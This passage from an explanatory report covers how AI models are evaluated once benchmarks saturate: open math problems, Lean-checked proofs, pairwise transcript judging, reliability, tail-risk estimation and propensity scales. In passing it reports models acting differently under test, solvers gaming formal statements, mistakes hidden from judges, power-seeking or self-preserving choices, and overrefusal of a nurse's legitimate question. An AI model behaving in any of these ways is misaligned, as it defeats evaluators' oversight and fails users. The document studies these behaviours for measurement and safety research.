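The 41.3% is a share of these 240 projects, not of the freelance economy. A $50 job counts as much as a $5,000 one, and the set leaves out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team. A client who used Fable 5.2 for all 240 would also have to check the results to find the 59% that fell short.

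### Unsolved problems

An unsolved problem has no answer key for a model to memorize. The human baseline is also much stronger than on an exam, because people have tried the problem and failed. For its first set of open problems, Epoch AI asked contributors how many mathematicians had seriously attempted each one, and the answers ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. Contributors also guessed how long the best-suited mathematician would need for an even chance of solving it. Their guesses ran from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years of full-time work, far beyond anything METR can time.

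*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. Counterexamples, which can be easier to find than general proofs, made up only a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

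One advantage of this method is that no AI company chose the problems. Every famous problem that is still open counts against the total, even if nobody has announced a failed attempt. But mentions measure fame, which is only loosely related to difficulty. The count also combines work by many models and mathematicians with different budgets, so it shows how fast mathematics is moving but not which model is best. At most 68 of the 100 problems are still open, so the list would run out in about thirteen months if 32 were solved every six months.

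*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) makes a similar comparison with older lists, such as Hilbert's problems and the Millennium problems, and calls the rate of solving them a crude metric. It notes that the number of new papers doubled in some areas in under a year, but that their value is hard to measure.

Company announcements are harder to interpret because readers usually see only the successes. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on problems where no one had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that each result had cost less than $2,000, but that OpenAI had not said how many other problems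 it had spent $2,000 on without success.

OpenAI's next release, on October 6, did come with a denominator. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and published results on 372. The success rate depends on what counts as a success:

| Definition of success | Problems | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI published a result | 372 | 9.3% |
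| OpenAI describes the problem as fully solved | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A complete computer-checked proof accompanies the result | about 156 | 3.9% |

Even the lowest of these rates is remarkable for open problems. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, so a rate means little unless readers know how the company chose the problems and how much computing it used on each. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the 372, so it is hard to tell how much human guidance the others received.

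### Benchmarks made of open problems

FrontierMath Erdős sets its problems and budget in advance and gives every model one attempt per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets. The model resolved five of the 68 conjectures at least once, instead of two, which would raise its score from 3% to 7%. One of the five was a problem Erdős posed in 1931, at eighteen. The model resolved two of the five in every attempt, one in two of four attempts, and the other two in only one of three attempts each.

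The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, about eleven times as much as the benchmark run. Reports of scores on open problems should therefore include what the attempts cost.

Some open problems may have no solution of the required kind. The Epoch AI collection consists of 50 problems that mostly ask for an object, such as a particular curve or matrix, which is hard to find but easy for a program to check. If no such object exists, every model fails. Epoch estimates that this is true of 10% to 40% of its problems, so the ceiling on scores is probably between 60% and 90%. Nobody knows which problems are the impossible ones. Epoch has also removed two problems because their checking programs would not have recognized correct solutions reliably.

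It is also hard to decide whether to credit a solution to humans or AI. In August 2026, Epoch marked a problem in algebra about the Mathieu group M23 as solved by humans, although one member of the team had said that nobody could clearly separate the human reasoning from the AI reasoning. The next day, Epoch provisionally credited AI with finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, although three people and Claude had worked on it together. In September, Epoch added a "human + AI" label for joint work and suggested counting such cases as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories. The previous rule counted them as human solutions, so the change could raise the AI total without any new problems being solved.

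Once someone publishes a solution to an open problem, later models may learn it in training, so Epoch AI tracks when each model's training data ends. As of October 29, the latest cutoff among the models it had tested on the Erdős problems was June 2026, before any of the solutions appeared. Evaluators can drop the solved problems when they test later models, but then only the problems that earlier models failed remain, and the two generations' scores are no longer directly comparable.

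Whether a proof counts as a new result also depends on who publishes first. OpenAI's October release included a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had excluded a whole strip before. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the same function and the distribution of prime numbers, is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the full hypothesis with the company's Claude models and released it on November 20. OpenAI's theorem follows immediately from the full hypothesis. If Alpöge's proof had come out first, OpenAI's theorem would not have been a new result, though proving it would have taken just as much ability.

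### How to check a proof that nobody can read

Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines long. At a thousand lines an hour, full time, a person would need more than eight years to read it. But it is written in Lean, a programming language for proofs, so a small program called the kernel can check each step against the rules of logic without the ability it took to find the proof.

One day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, using four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days before. One is that the code must compile, and dozens of people reported that it did. Another is that the statement must express the Riemann hypothesis. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den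 Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that Alpöge therefore could not have worded it to suit his proof.

The code also has to prove that exact statement and not a similar one, and two independent tools confirmed that it does. Finally, the proof has to be valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of the independent checkers needed only about 28 minutes for the whole proof.

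People therefore had to judge only whether a short definition means what mathematicians think it means. This is much easier than judging the proof, but it still takes an expert, and less famous problems get less attention. Four days after OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. A careless or dishonest solver could, for example, redefine a term so that a conjecture becomes trivially true. To prevent this, the checking program that Adamczewski and Bloom use compares every definition with a trusted copy.

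Machine checking can also understate a model's ability. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, particularly if the argument relies on published theorems that Mathlib doesn't contain yet. This obstacle is shrinking. Anthropic reports that its newest models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

A Lean certificate shows that a theorem is true, but not whether the proof contains a new idea or whether that idea will be useful elsewhere. Two days after the release, KIberblick observed that nobody had yet understood Alpöge's proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in OpenAI's October papers, but only if and when they understand those ideas (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026). Even counting ideas takes expert judgment. GPT-6 Astra disproved one Erdős conjecture six times,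 and after a first look Adamczewski and Bloom think the six proofs contain three distinct arguments.

### Work that only experts can judge

First Proof, a project by research mathematicians, uses human referees to assess AI systems' answers to research problems. The contributors took the problems from their own research and had already solved them, but had not published the answers. In the second round, thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems without knowing which system had written each one. Each submission had two or three referees. At least one system received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. The referees also assessed novelty, clarity and the accuracy of citations, and could ask for revisions, as a journal would.

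That required between 78 and 117 expert reviews, and the organizers would have to repeat the effort for every new system. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which describes the company's attempts at the first round, says correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. The referees had an advantage because somebody already knew how to solve each problem. If only the model has solved a problem, an expert who can't follow its argument has no other solution to compare it with.

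Most valuable work can't be checked automatically in the way that Lean checks a mathematical proof. A research plan, a legal strategy or a diagnosis of why a company is losing money can be wrong in ways that only a very good researcher, lawyer or manager would notice. METR's researchers design evaluations for a living, so they were able to reject the ones that models had designed.

Judges who are weaker than the model they are marking can still catch some mistakes, and on average they may rank models correctly. Their ranking becomes misleading when one model's mistakes are harder to notice than another's. Suppose one model makes a serious mistake in 10% of its reports and judges catch a fifth of them, so they reject 2% of the reports. Another model makes serious mistakes in 20% of its reports, but they are so plausible that judges catch only a twentieth of them and reject 1% of the reports.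 The second model would then appear twice as reliable even though it makes serious mistakes twice as often. Collecting more reports would not correct the ranking, but it would make the testers more confident in it.

Testers can grade some work by waiting for the outcome. They can check whether a forecast came true, and a clinical trial can show whether a proposed drug works, even if the reasoning behind it is obscure. But outcomes can take years, and luck affects them, so a single success is weak evidence that the decision was good.

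Testers can also use other AI models as judges, since they may be as capable as the work's author. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses them to rank problems by importance. Models from four families compare problems in pairs, and a statistical model combines their judgments into a ranking, much as Chatbot Arena does with human votes. ProofAtlas describes the result as a model-based assessment rather than an expert consensus. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI's October release covers 90 of the 500 problems. OpenAI's own models were among the judges that chose the list.

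## What can a benchmark still show once every model passes it?

A pass records only that a model's answer was right, not how the model reached it, whether it would get it right again, or how many words, minutes or tries it needed. Evaluators often already have this information, because they can save a full transcript of each attempt.

Consistency is the easiest of these to measure. The makers of *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on four decades of satellite images, put 226 questions to each model three times. Their counts give these percentages:

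| Model | Right on a single try (average) | Right all three times | Right at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.8% | 85.4% | 91.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.0% | 77.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 80.7% | 68.1% | 89.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.4% | 18.6% | 62.8% |

A leaderboard based on single attempts would show GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek Flash as tied. But when the models attempt each question several times, Astra leads by nine points on questions answered correctly every time, and DeepSeek Flash leads by five on questions answered correctly at least once. Astra would therefore suit someone who can't check the answers, while someone who can recognize a right answer and try again would do better with DeepSeek Flash.

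Models also get the same credit for passing whether they write 500 words of reasoning or 50,000. Testers can make an easy test hard again by limiting how much reasoning models write. *The NCRI domains* describes an ability score for models with their chain of thought (the reasoning they write before answering) turned off. The score comes from the simplest item response model, fitted to questions at 76 levels of difficulty. Such a score can separate models that all pass with unlimited reasoning, but it measures them under a restriction that most users don't impose.

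### Estimating ability from correct answers

How a model solves easy problems may also indicate how well it would do on harder ones. A team from LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and several other institutions tested this in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). They simulated saturation with past models so they could check each prediction against the models' results on harder items.

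The researchers grouped models by half-year of release. In the main test, they predicted the abilities of eight models from late 2025 and eight from early 2026. For each group, they used seven or eight models of known ability from the preceding half-year as references. They combined several benchmarks in each of four fields: science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

The researchers then put each item in the "saturated" set if the three strongest reference models all solved it, and in the "unsaturated" set otherwise. The prediction methods received only correct transcripts from the saturated set, on up to 100 items per field and period. The researchers used the unsaturated set to measure the abilities that the methods had to predict.

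For that measurement they used a two-parameter item response model that allowed for guessing. They fitted the items' difficulties and discriminations once, to all the models, and then estimated each model's θ from the unsaturated items alone. The "true" abilities are therefore estimates too. In the fit to all items, the 95% intervals for recent models were about ±0.15 in science and mathematics and about ±0.4 in cybersecurity.

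Accuracy could not help with the predictions, because every transcript was correct. The baseline therefore gave each new model the average ability of the reference models. The researchers compared it with four methods:

- **Text features:** a regression on properties such as length, hedging words, self-corrections and the number of tool calls.
- **Embeddings:** a regression on lists of numbers that represent the transcripts' text.
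- **Absolute scoring:** an AI judge reads one transcript and rates the model's capability from 1 to 10.
- **Pairwise judging:** an AI judge reads two correct transcripts for the same problem and says which came from the more capable model.

Pairwise judging works much like the head-to-head ratings on Chatbot Arena, but the researchers calibrate it against known abilities. Suppose the judge picks a new model over a reference model in 80 of 100 comparisons. Adding one to each count, which avoids infinite values, gives log odds of log(81/21) = 1.35. If a one-unit lead in ability (θ) produced log odds of 1.5 among the reference models, the new model's estimated lead is 1.35/1.5 = 0.9. The final prediction is a weighted average of such estimates and the reference models' mean ability.

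These are the average squared errors, in units of θ:

| Method | Coding | Cybersecurity | Science | Mathematics | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.14 | 1.39 | 0.65 | 1.32 | 1.37 |
| Text features | 0.70 | 1.57 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Embeddings | 1.69 | 1.29 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 1.01 |
| Absolute scoring | 1.41 | 1.48 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

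Pairwise judging cut the error from 1.37 to 0.26, which reduces a typical miss from about 1.2 units to 0.5. The gain was significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics, under a test that also penalized methods for unstable predictions.

The baseline is also easy to beat, because it assumes that new models are no better than old ones. The paper lists each model's ability, which allows a rough check on how much of the gain comes from telling the new models apart. In coding, the abilities of the eight models from early 2026 had a variance of about 0.11, so predicting their average for all eight would have matched pairwise judging's error of 0.11. The models from late 2025 differed more, with a variance of about 0.62, and pairwise judging's error was only 0.17. Pairwise judging therefore did separate the late 2025 models, but its result for early 2026 may mostly reflect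 progress between generations.

Weaker models could still fail items in the "saturated" set, so the researchers also tried a stricter version that kept only items solved by every reference and target model. The table gives pairwise judging's error as a multiple of the baseline's:

| Field | Items solved by the three strongest reference models | Items solved by every model |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.33 | 1.18 |
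| Mathematics | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Coding | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.19 | 0.40 |

When every model passes a benchmark, evaluators can still learn a good deal about ability from correct transcripts in coding and cybersecurity, a little in mathematics, and nothing useful in science. Science answers are often short, while two agents can reach the same working program in very different ways.

### Which parts of a transcript matter

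The researchers removed parts of the transcripts to find out where the information was. Removing any one third of a transcript made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. In cybersecurity, removing the last third raised the error by 0.43 and removing the middle third raised it by 0.16. The middle third also mattered somewhat in science.

The kind of text mattered more. Removing the models' reasoning raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding, from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. The rise in mathematics was not significant. Removing the tool calls and their results raised the error in cybersecurity from 0.20 to 0.79 but had no effect in coding, although tool calls and results make up about half the text in both fields. Removing the messages addressed to the user made no significant difference in any field.

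The makers of the strongest models usually hide the models' reasoning, which makes testing them harder. With all reasoning removed, pairwise judging still beat the baseline on coding for all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

In one example, two models correctly answered a question about the energy levels of a simple quantum system. The weaker model, gpt-oss-20b, recalled a standard result, and the stronger one, GLM-5.2, derived it. The pairwise judge picked GLM-5.2 whichever transcript came first, while the absolute judge gave both models a 6. But GLM-5.2's derivation contained a false statement about a sum of squares, and neither judge flagged it. If judges reward the presence of a derivation more than its correctness, a developer could raise a weak model's estimate by training it to write longer explanations.

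Wrong answer keys are a problem here too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong or unphysical reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. On such a question, a filter for "correct" transcripts keeps the mistaken ones and discards the sound ones. The saturation study avoided much of this problem by using a verified subset of that exam.

Pairwise judging cost $55 to $105 per half-year of models, compared with $2 to $7 for absolute scoring. Writing and timing new tasks costs far more. But adding items can make pairwise judging worse, as it did in mathematics in early 2026, probably because each item repeated the same bias.

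### Why a new kind of model broke the method

The researchers also repeated the test in science and mathematics on earlier models, going back to early 2024. Pairwise judging did not improve on the baseline in four of the ten periods: mathematics in early 2024, early 2025 and early 2026, and science in late 2024.

The worst of these cases was mathematics in early 2025, when the first reasoning models entered the test. Pairwise judging had a squared error of 0.24 for the three non-reasoning models and 6.20 for the five reasoning models, which it placed 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. For comparison, the best models of late 2024 and early 2026 were about 2.4 units apart in mathematics.

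The failure seems to come from how different the new models are from the reference models, rather than from their greater ability alone. When the researchers predicted the science abilities of early 2026's models, the error rose as the references got older, from 0.25 with references from late 2025 to 10.39 with references from 2023. In the main test, the error did not grow as new models moved further above the strongest reference model. With the references held fixed, models older than the references were as hard to place as newer ones at the same distance in time.

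A likely explanation is the calibration step, which estimates how much a lead in ability affects solutions to easy problems and assumes that new models follow the same pattern. Long written reasoning helps greatly with hard mathematics but may barely change the solution to an easy problem. Suppose one unit of ability now adds only 0.4, instead of 1.5, to the log odds that a judge prefers the new model. If the judge prefers it 80% of the time, its lead is nearly 3.5 units, but the old calibration would give 0.9.

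Unfamiliar text may also have misled the judges, which were older models. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the error fell from 6.20 to 3.37, though with only five models this drop could be due to chance. The regression on text features did far worse. Its squared error in mathematics was 578, a typical error of 24 units on a scale where every model in the study lay between −5 and 3. The regression was fitted to models that wrote no long reasoning, and it probably extended its slopes far beyond that data, much as the Mega Test's norms extended past the last reported scores.

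Testers could not have found this problem by predicting each reference model's results from the others', because all the reference models were of the old kind. They would have needed to test at least one of the new models directly on hard items.

### Humanity's First Exam

Testers can also require a model to answer the same question correctly several times, rather than reading its transcripts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach with questions that most people can answer. For example, a model must count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them in the foreground of a picture, or name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

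The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three close variants that change details such as the wording, objects or layout. The original had to be simple and relatable, and a model's failure on it had to look absurd. At least one of five models also had to get the original wrong at least once in four tries.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and with four tries they could solve every family of questions. The stricter measure, family pass⁴, credits a model with a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on repeated tries. The top five averaged 86% on this measure. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

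Requiring consistency also restores much of the test's power to separate models. Across 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scores with four tries ranged from 98.5% to 100%, while family pass⁴ ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. This measure also has a ceiling, and the best model is within eight points of it.

A model's errors cluster on certain questions, so most families have none. Assuming four tries at each question, a model needs 16 right answers to pass a family. If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, the model would pass only 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61% of families. The actual figure is much higher because of the clustering.

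Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 31% of errors were about position, direction or path, and 23% were miscounts. The visual share is high partly because 58% of the questions include images, but the figures still imply that models failed those questions at least 1.9 times as often as text ones.

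Other tests have found the same weakness. Misread images caused 57% of failures in *TuringSpace* (2026), which uses interactive versions of the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), they caused 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models, and models that failed the same task usually failed for the same reason. A model may therefore be a poor check on another company's model.

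Variants can also expose memorized answers on old tests, because a model that knows the material should lose little accuracy when the questions are reworded. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that rewording MMLU questions cut six models' accuracy by 7.0 points on average, and by 19.8 points in law.

### How small error rates compound

Consistency matters most when a model has to complete many steps without help. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, the chance that all 50 steps of a job succeed is

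0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

This calculation assumes that every step has the same success rate, that errors on different steps are independent, and that a single uncorrected error ruins the job.

| Success rate per step | Expected errors on a 100-question test | Chance of completing a 50-step job |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 4 | 13% |
| 98% | 2 | 36% |
| 99% | 1 | 61% |
| 99.8% | 0.2 | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 95% |

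Raising accuracy from 98% to 99.8% removes fewer than two errors on a 100-question test, which could easily be luck. But on a job with 50 independent steps that must all succeed, the same improvement at each step raises the success rate from 36% to 90%. Differences between scores near a benchmark's ceiling are the hardest to measure reliably and, for long jobs, the most important. METR's 80% time horizons partly address this by requiring an 80% chance of success on the whole task, rather than 50%.

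The success rate on whole jobs can be lower or higher than the independence assumption predicts. A model that averages 98% per step will fail every job if it always fails one kind of step, such as reading a dial, and every job contains exactly one such step. If its errors instead all fall in the same 2% of jobs, it will complete the other 98%. A 98% average per step is therefore compatible with almost any success rate on the job. Agents can also notice and repair mistakes, and repairing half of them would raise the effective rate per step to 99% and the chance of finishing to 61%. An early mistake that goes unnoticed can make later ones more likely.

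Software engineers express reliability in "nines", and *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) suggests moving toward that standard for language models. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 tries, testers need about 3,000 successes in a row, and for five nines (99.999%) about 300,000. Because the failures were systematic, Kim, Gu and colleagues could concentrate on the versions of school mathematics problems where failures were most likely, which reduced the number of runs by a factor of up to 156.

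When failures are systematic, reliability also depends on the user. A model that misreads images will fail an accountant who uploads photographs of receipts far more often than a novelist who uploads nothing. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) argues that testers should assess reliability for specified users and conditions. A representative sample of a user's work may reveal fewer new faults than a set of trick questions, but it gives better evidence of how often the model will fail that user. The questions in Humanity's First Exam were selected from those that had already tripped up a model, so its 86% does not estimate how consistent the best models are in everyday use.

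## Can tendencies such as honesty or harmful behaviour be measured at the extremes?

More ability never lowers a model's score on a fair test, but a stronger propensity can. For example, a model that rarely refuses will help with some dangerous requests, while one that refuses at the slightest doubt will turn away a nurse who asks about overdoses. Propensities also depend more on the situation than abilities do. A model that can multiply two large numbers in an exam can almost certainly do so in a spreadsheet, but one that answers quiz questions honestly may still mislead a user into thinking it ran a search.

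The best rate of seriously harmful behavior is zero, and well-behaved models come close to it. They score at the floor of the test, as GPT-6 Astra did when OpenAI measured how often it went beyond its authorized target. A result of 0% doesn't show whether a model would fail once in ten thousand uses or once in ten million.

### How much a clean record proves

If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound is about 3 in 10,000, which still allows about 300 failures in a million uses.

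The true rate may be far below the bound. But the bound can also be too low, because the calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use and that the grader detects every failure. If the grader detects only three-quarters of them, the bound rises to 4 in 10,000. If the 10,000 trials consist of 100 prompts repeated 100 times each, testers learn a lot about those prompts but can conclude only that fewer than about 3% of all prompts are dangerous.

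Trying each prompt only once has the opposite weakness. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get around their training. They compared one answer per request, built from the most likely next word at each step, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
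|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many tries, mistakes by the grader, which was another model, matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even for a model that never gave a harmful answer. Olmo's 17.9% implies a false-alarm rate of at most about one in 50,000 on its answers, so such mistakes probably don't explain most of the increase.

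Small changes in wording also had large effects. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one request was five in a trillion, but it rose to 1.5 in 1,000 for the worst of the 25 rewordings.

Nobody can sample a trillion answers, so the researchers used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers. They then weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. A harmful answer that the unsafe version gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling and required only a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. But the ordinary samples contained only 10,000 answers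 per request, which is too few to check a figure as small as five in a trillion.

This method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers don't have for closed models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates rare-event probabilities for ten open-weight and two frontier models, but only for one kind of behavior, excessive use of computing resources.

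### Do safety benchmarks measure one thing?

Developers often report results from several safety benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examined whether it makes sense to average them. The researchers collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items, counted safe answers as correct, and fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variance in the models' scores, compared with 47% for a single factor.

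Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. Models that did well on two of the main tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). Since most of the eight benchmarks reward refusals, a model could raise its average by refusing more of everything.

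The factor names are only approximate. Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, ended up in the truthfulness factor. One version of the procedure for choosing the number of factors supported two instead of three.

Adaptive testing, which picks each item to suit the model's estimated level, made some of the benchmarks much shorter. On three benchmarks, about ten items were enough to estimate a model's full score, a reduction of 97% to 99%, and the errors were 18% to 34% smaller than with ten random items. With 50 items, however, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that a short test can reproduce the results of a long one even if neither predicts safety in deployment.

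The same statistics can help auditors notice when a model's pattern of answers doesn't fit its overall score, such as when it fails easy items and passes hard ones. Using these checks with records of earlier results, researchers caught most of the models they had instructed to behave differently under test. They could also usually tell when a provider had swapped one model for another. But they tried the checks only on models that were following a prompt, and a model trained to evade detection might be harder to catch.

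These methods have the same problem at the floor that ability tests have at the ceiling. A model that answers every item safely has no finite maximum-likelihood score, so its reported score depends heavily on the researchers' assumptions.

### A scale where too much is as bad as too little

In ordinary item response theory, a higher θ always means a better chance of success. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, replaced this curve with a two-sided one for propensities. Each item has an ideal band from a lower limit l to an upper limit u, and a model with propensity θ succeeds with probability

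P = A × 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − l))) × 1 / (1 + exp(−a(u − θ)))

One fraction approaches zero when the model has too little of the propensity, and the other when it has too much. The constant A makes P equal to 1 in the middle of the band. The researchers also increase the slope a for narrow bands, which keeps P near 50% at both limits. If an item has no upper limit, the last fraction is always 1 and the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter model.

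Here is an ordinary item with a difficulty of −1 beside a two-sided item with a band from −1 to 1, both with a basic slope of 1:

| Propensity θ | Success on the ordinary item | Success on the two-sided item |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 27% | 7% |
| −1 | 50% | 57% |
| 0 | 73% | 100% |
| 1 | 88% | 57% |
| 2 | 95% | 7% |
| 3 | 98% | 0.5% |

The width of the band depends on the stakes. Suppose a model prefers red things to blue ones and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads the model to choose the wrong pot. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can have a much stronger preference and still choose correctly.

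Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried the method on twelve models and four propensities, including risk aversion and "ultracrepidarianism", the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge. They used prompts to push each model to seven levels, from −3 to +3, and the estimates mostly moved as intended. But when they pushed OpenAI's o1 to −3 on ultracrepidarianism, the estimate was −13.68, plus or minus 393. The likely cause is that once a model is outside the band of every relevant item, its answers don't show how far outside it is, just as a perfect exam score doesn't show how much more the student knows.

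Propensities also slightly improved predictions of which questions a model would get right. The researchers compared a predictor that used only the abilities each question requires with one that also used propensities. On benchmarks neither predictor had seen, the second was 1.9 percentage points more likely to rank a success above a failure. It showed no significant gain on familiar benchmarks.

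In October 2026, some of the same researchers released a larger set of materials. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 8,376 multiple-choice items covering 28 propensities, including risk aversion, need for power, psychopathy and conformity. Each propensity has a scale from −3 to +3. On the cooperativeness scale, a model at −3 would refuse to connect its power grid to a neighbor's even if refusing destroyed its own sector. A model at 0 cooperates only when that serves its goal.

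Each item should separate two neighboring levels. For example, a model at −3 should get an item with the interval [−2, +3] wrong, and a model at any higher level should get it right. GPT-4o wrote the items to fit intended intervals, and GPT-5.1 then judged the intervals from the finished items. The two agreed exactly on 30.5% of the items and were within one level at both ends on 83.2%. Agreement to within one level is a weak result because each item is supposed to detect a difference of one level.

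Romero and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the intervals, and they have not yet used the battery to estimate any AI system's propensities. Honesty is not one of the 28 propensities, although it overlaps with two that are, Machiavellianism and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on matters outside one's knowledge). Each item describes a situation and offers a choice, but a model that picks the cooperative option in a written test may act differently when it controls a real system.

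### Forecasting failures that testing hasn't produced

A developer may want to know how bad the worst of a million prompts will be after testing only a thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with extreme-value statistics, which engineers also use to estimate the size of rare floods. Even a prompt that has never produced a harmful answer has some probability p of producing one, called its elicitation probability. The researchers convert p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. They then fit a straight line to these points and extend it to rarer prompts.

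On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the worst probability by a constant factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has p = 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000. If the worst prompt in 1,000 had p = 10⁻⁵ instead, the forecast for 100,000 would be about 0.011, roughly a ninth as high.

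To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely each prompt was to produce a particular harmful sentence, then tried to forecast from a small sample how high that likelihood would be for the worst prompt in a large set. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

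They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions under different system prompts (the developer's standing instructions). Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no prompt in the sample had made the bad option the more likely choice, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

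A later test, on prompts that people had sent to chatbots, had worse results. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took prompts marked as toxic and scored each by the probability that the model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven open-weight models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

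Angell and colleagues had more success with a related forecast, but their test was easier. They randomly split 7,725 reworded requests into a sample and a set to predict, so both contained versions of nearly all 309 original requests. The set to predict was also only about twice as large as the sample.

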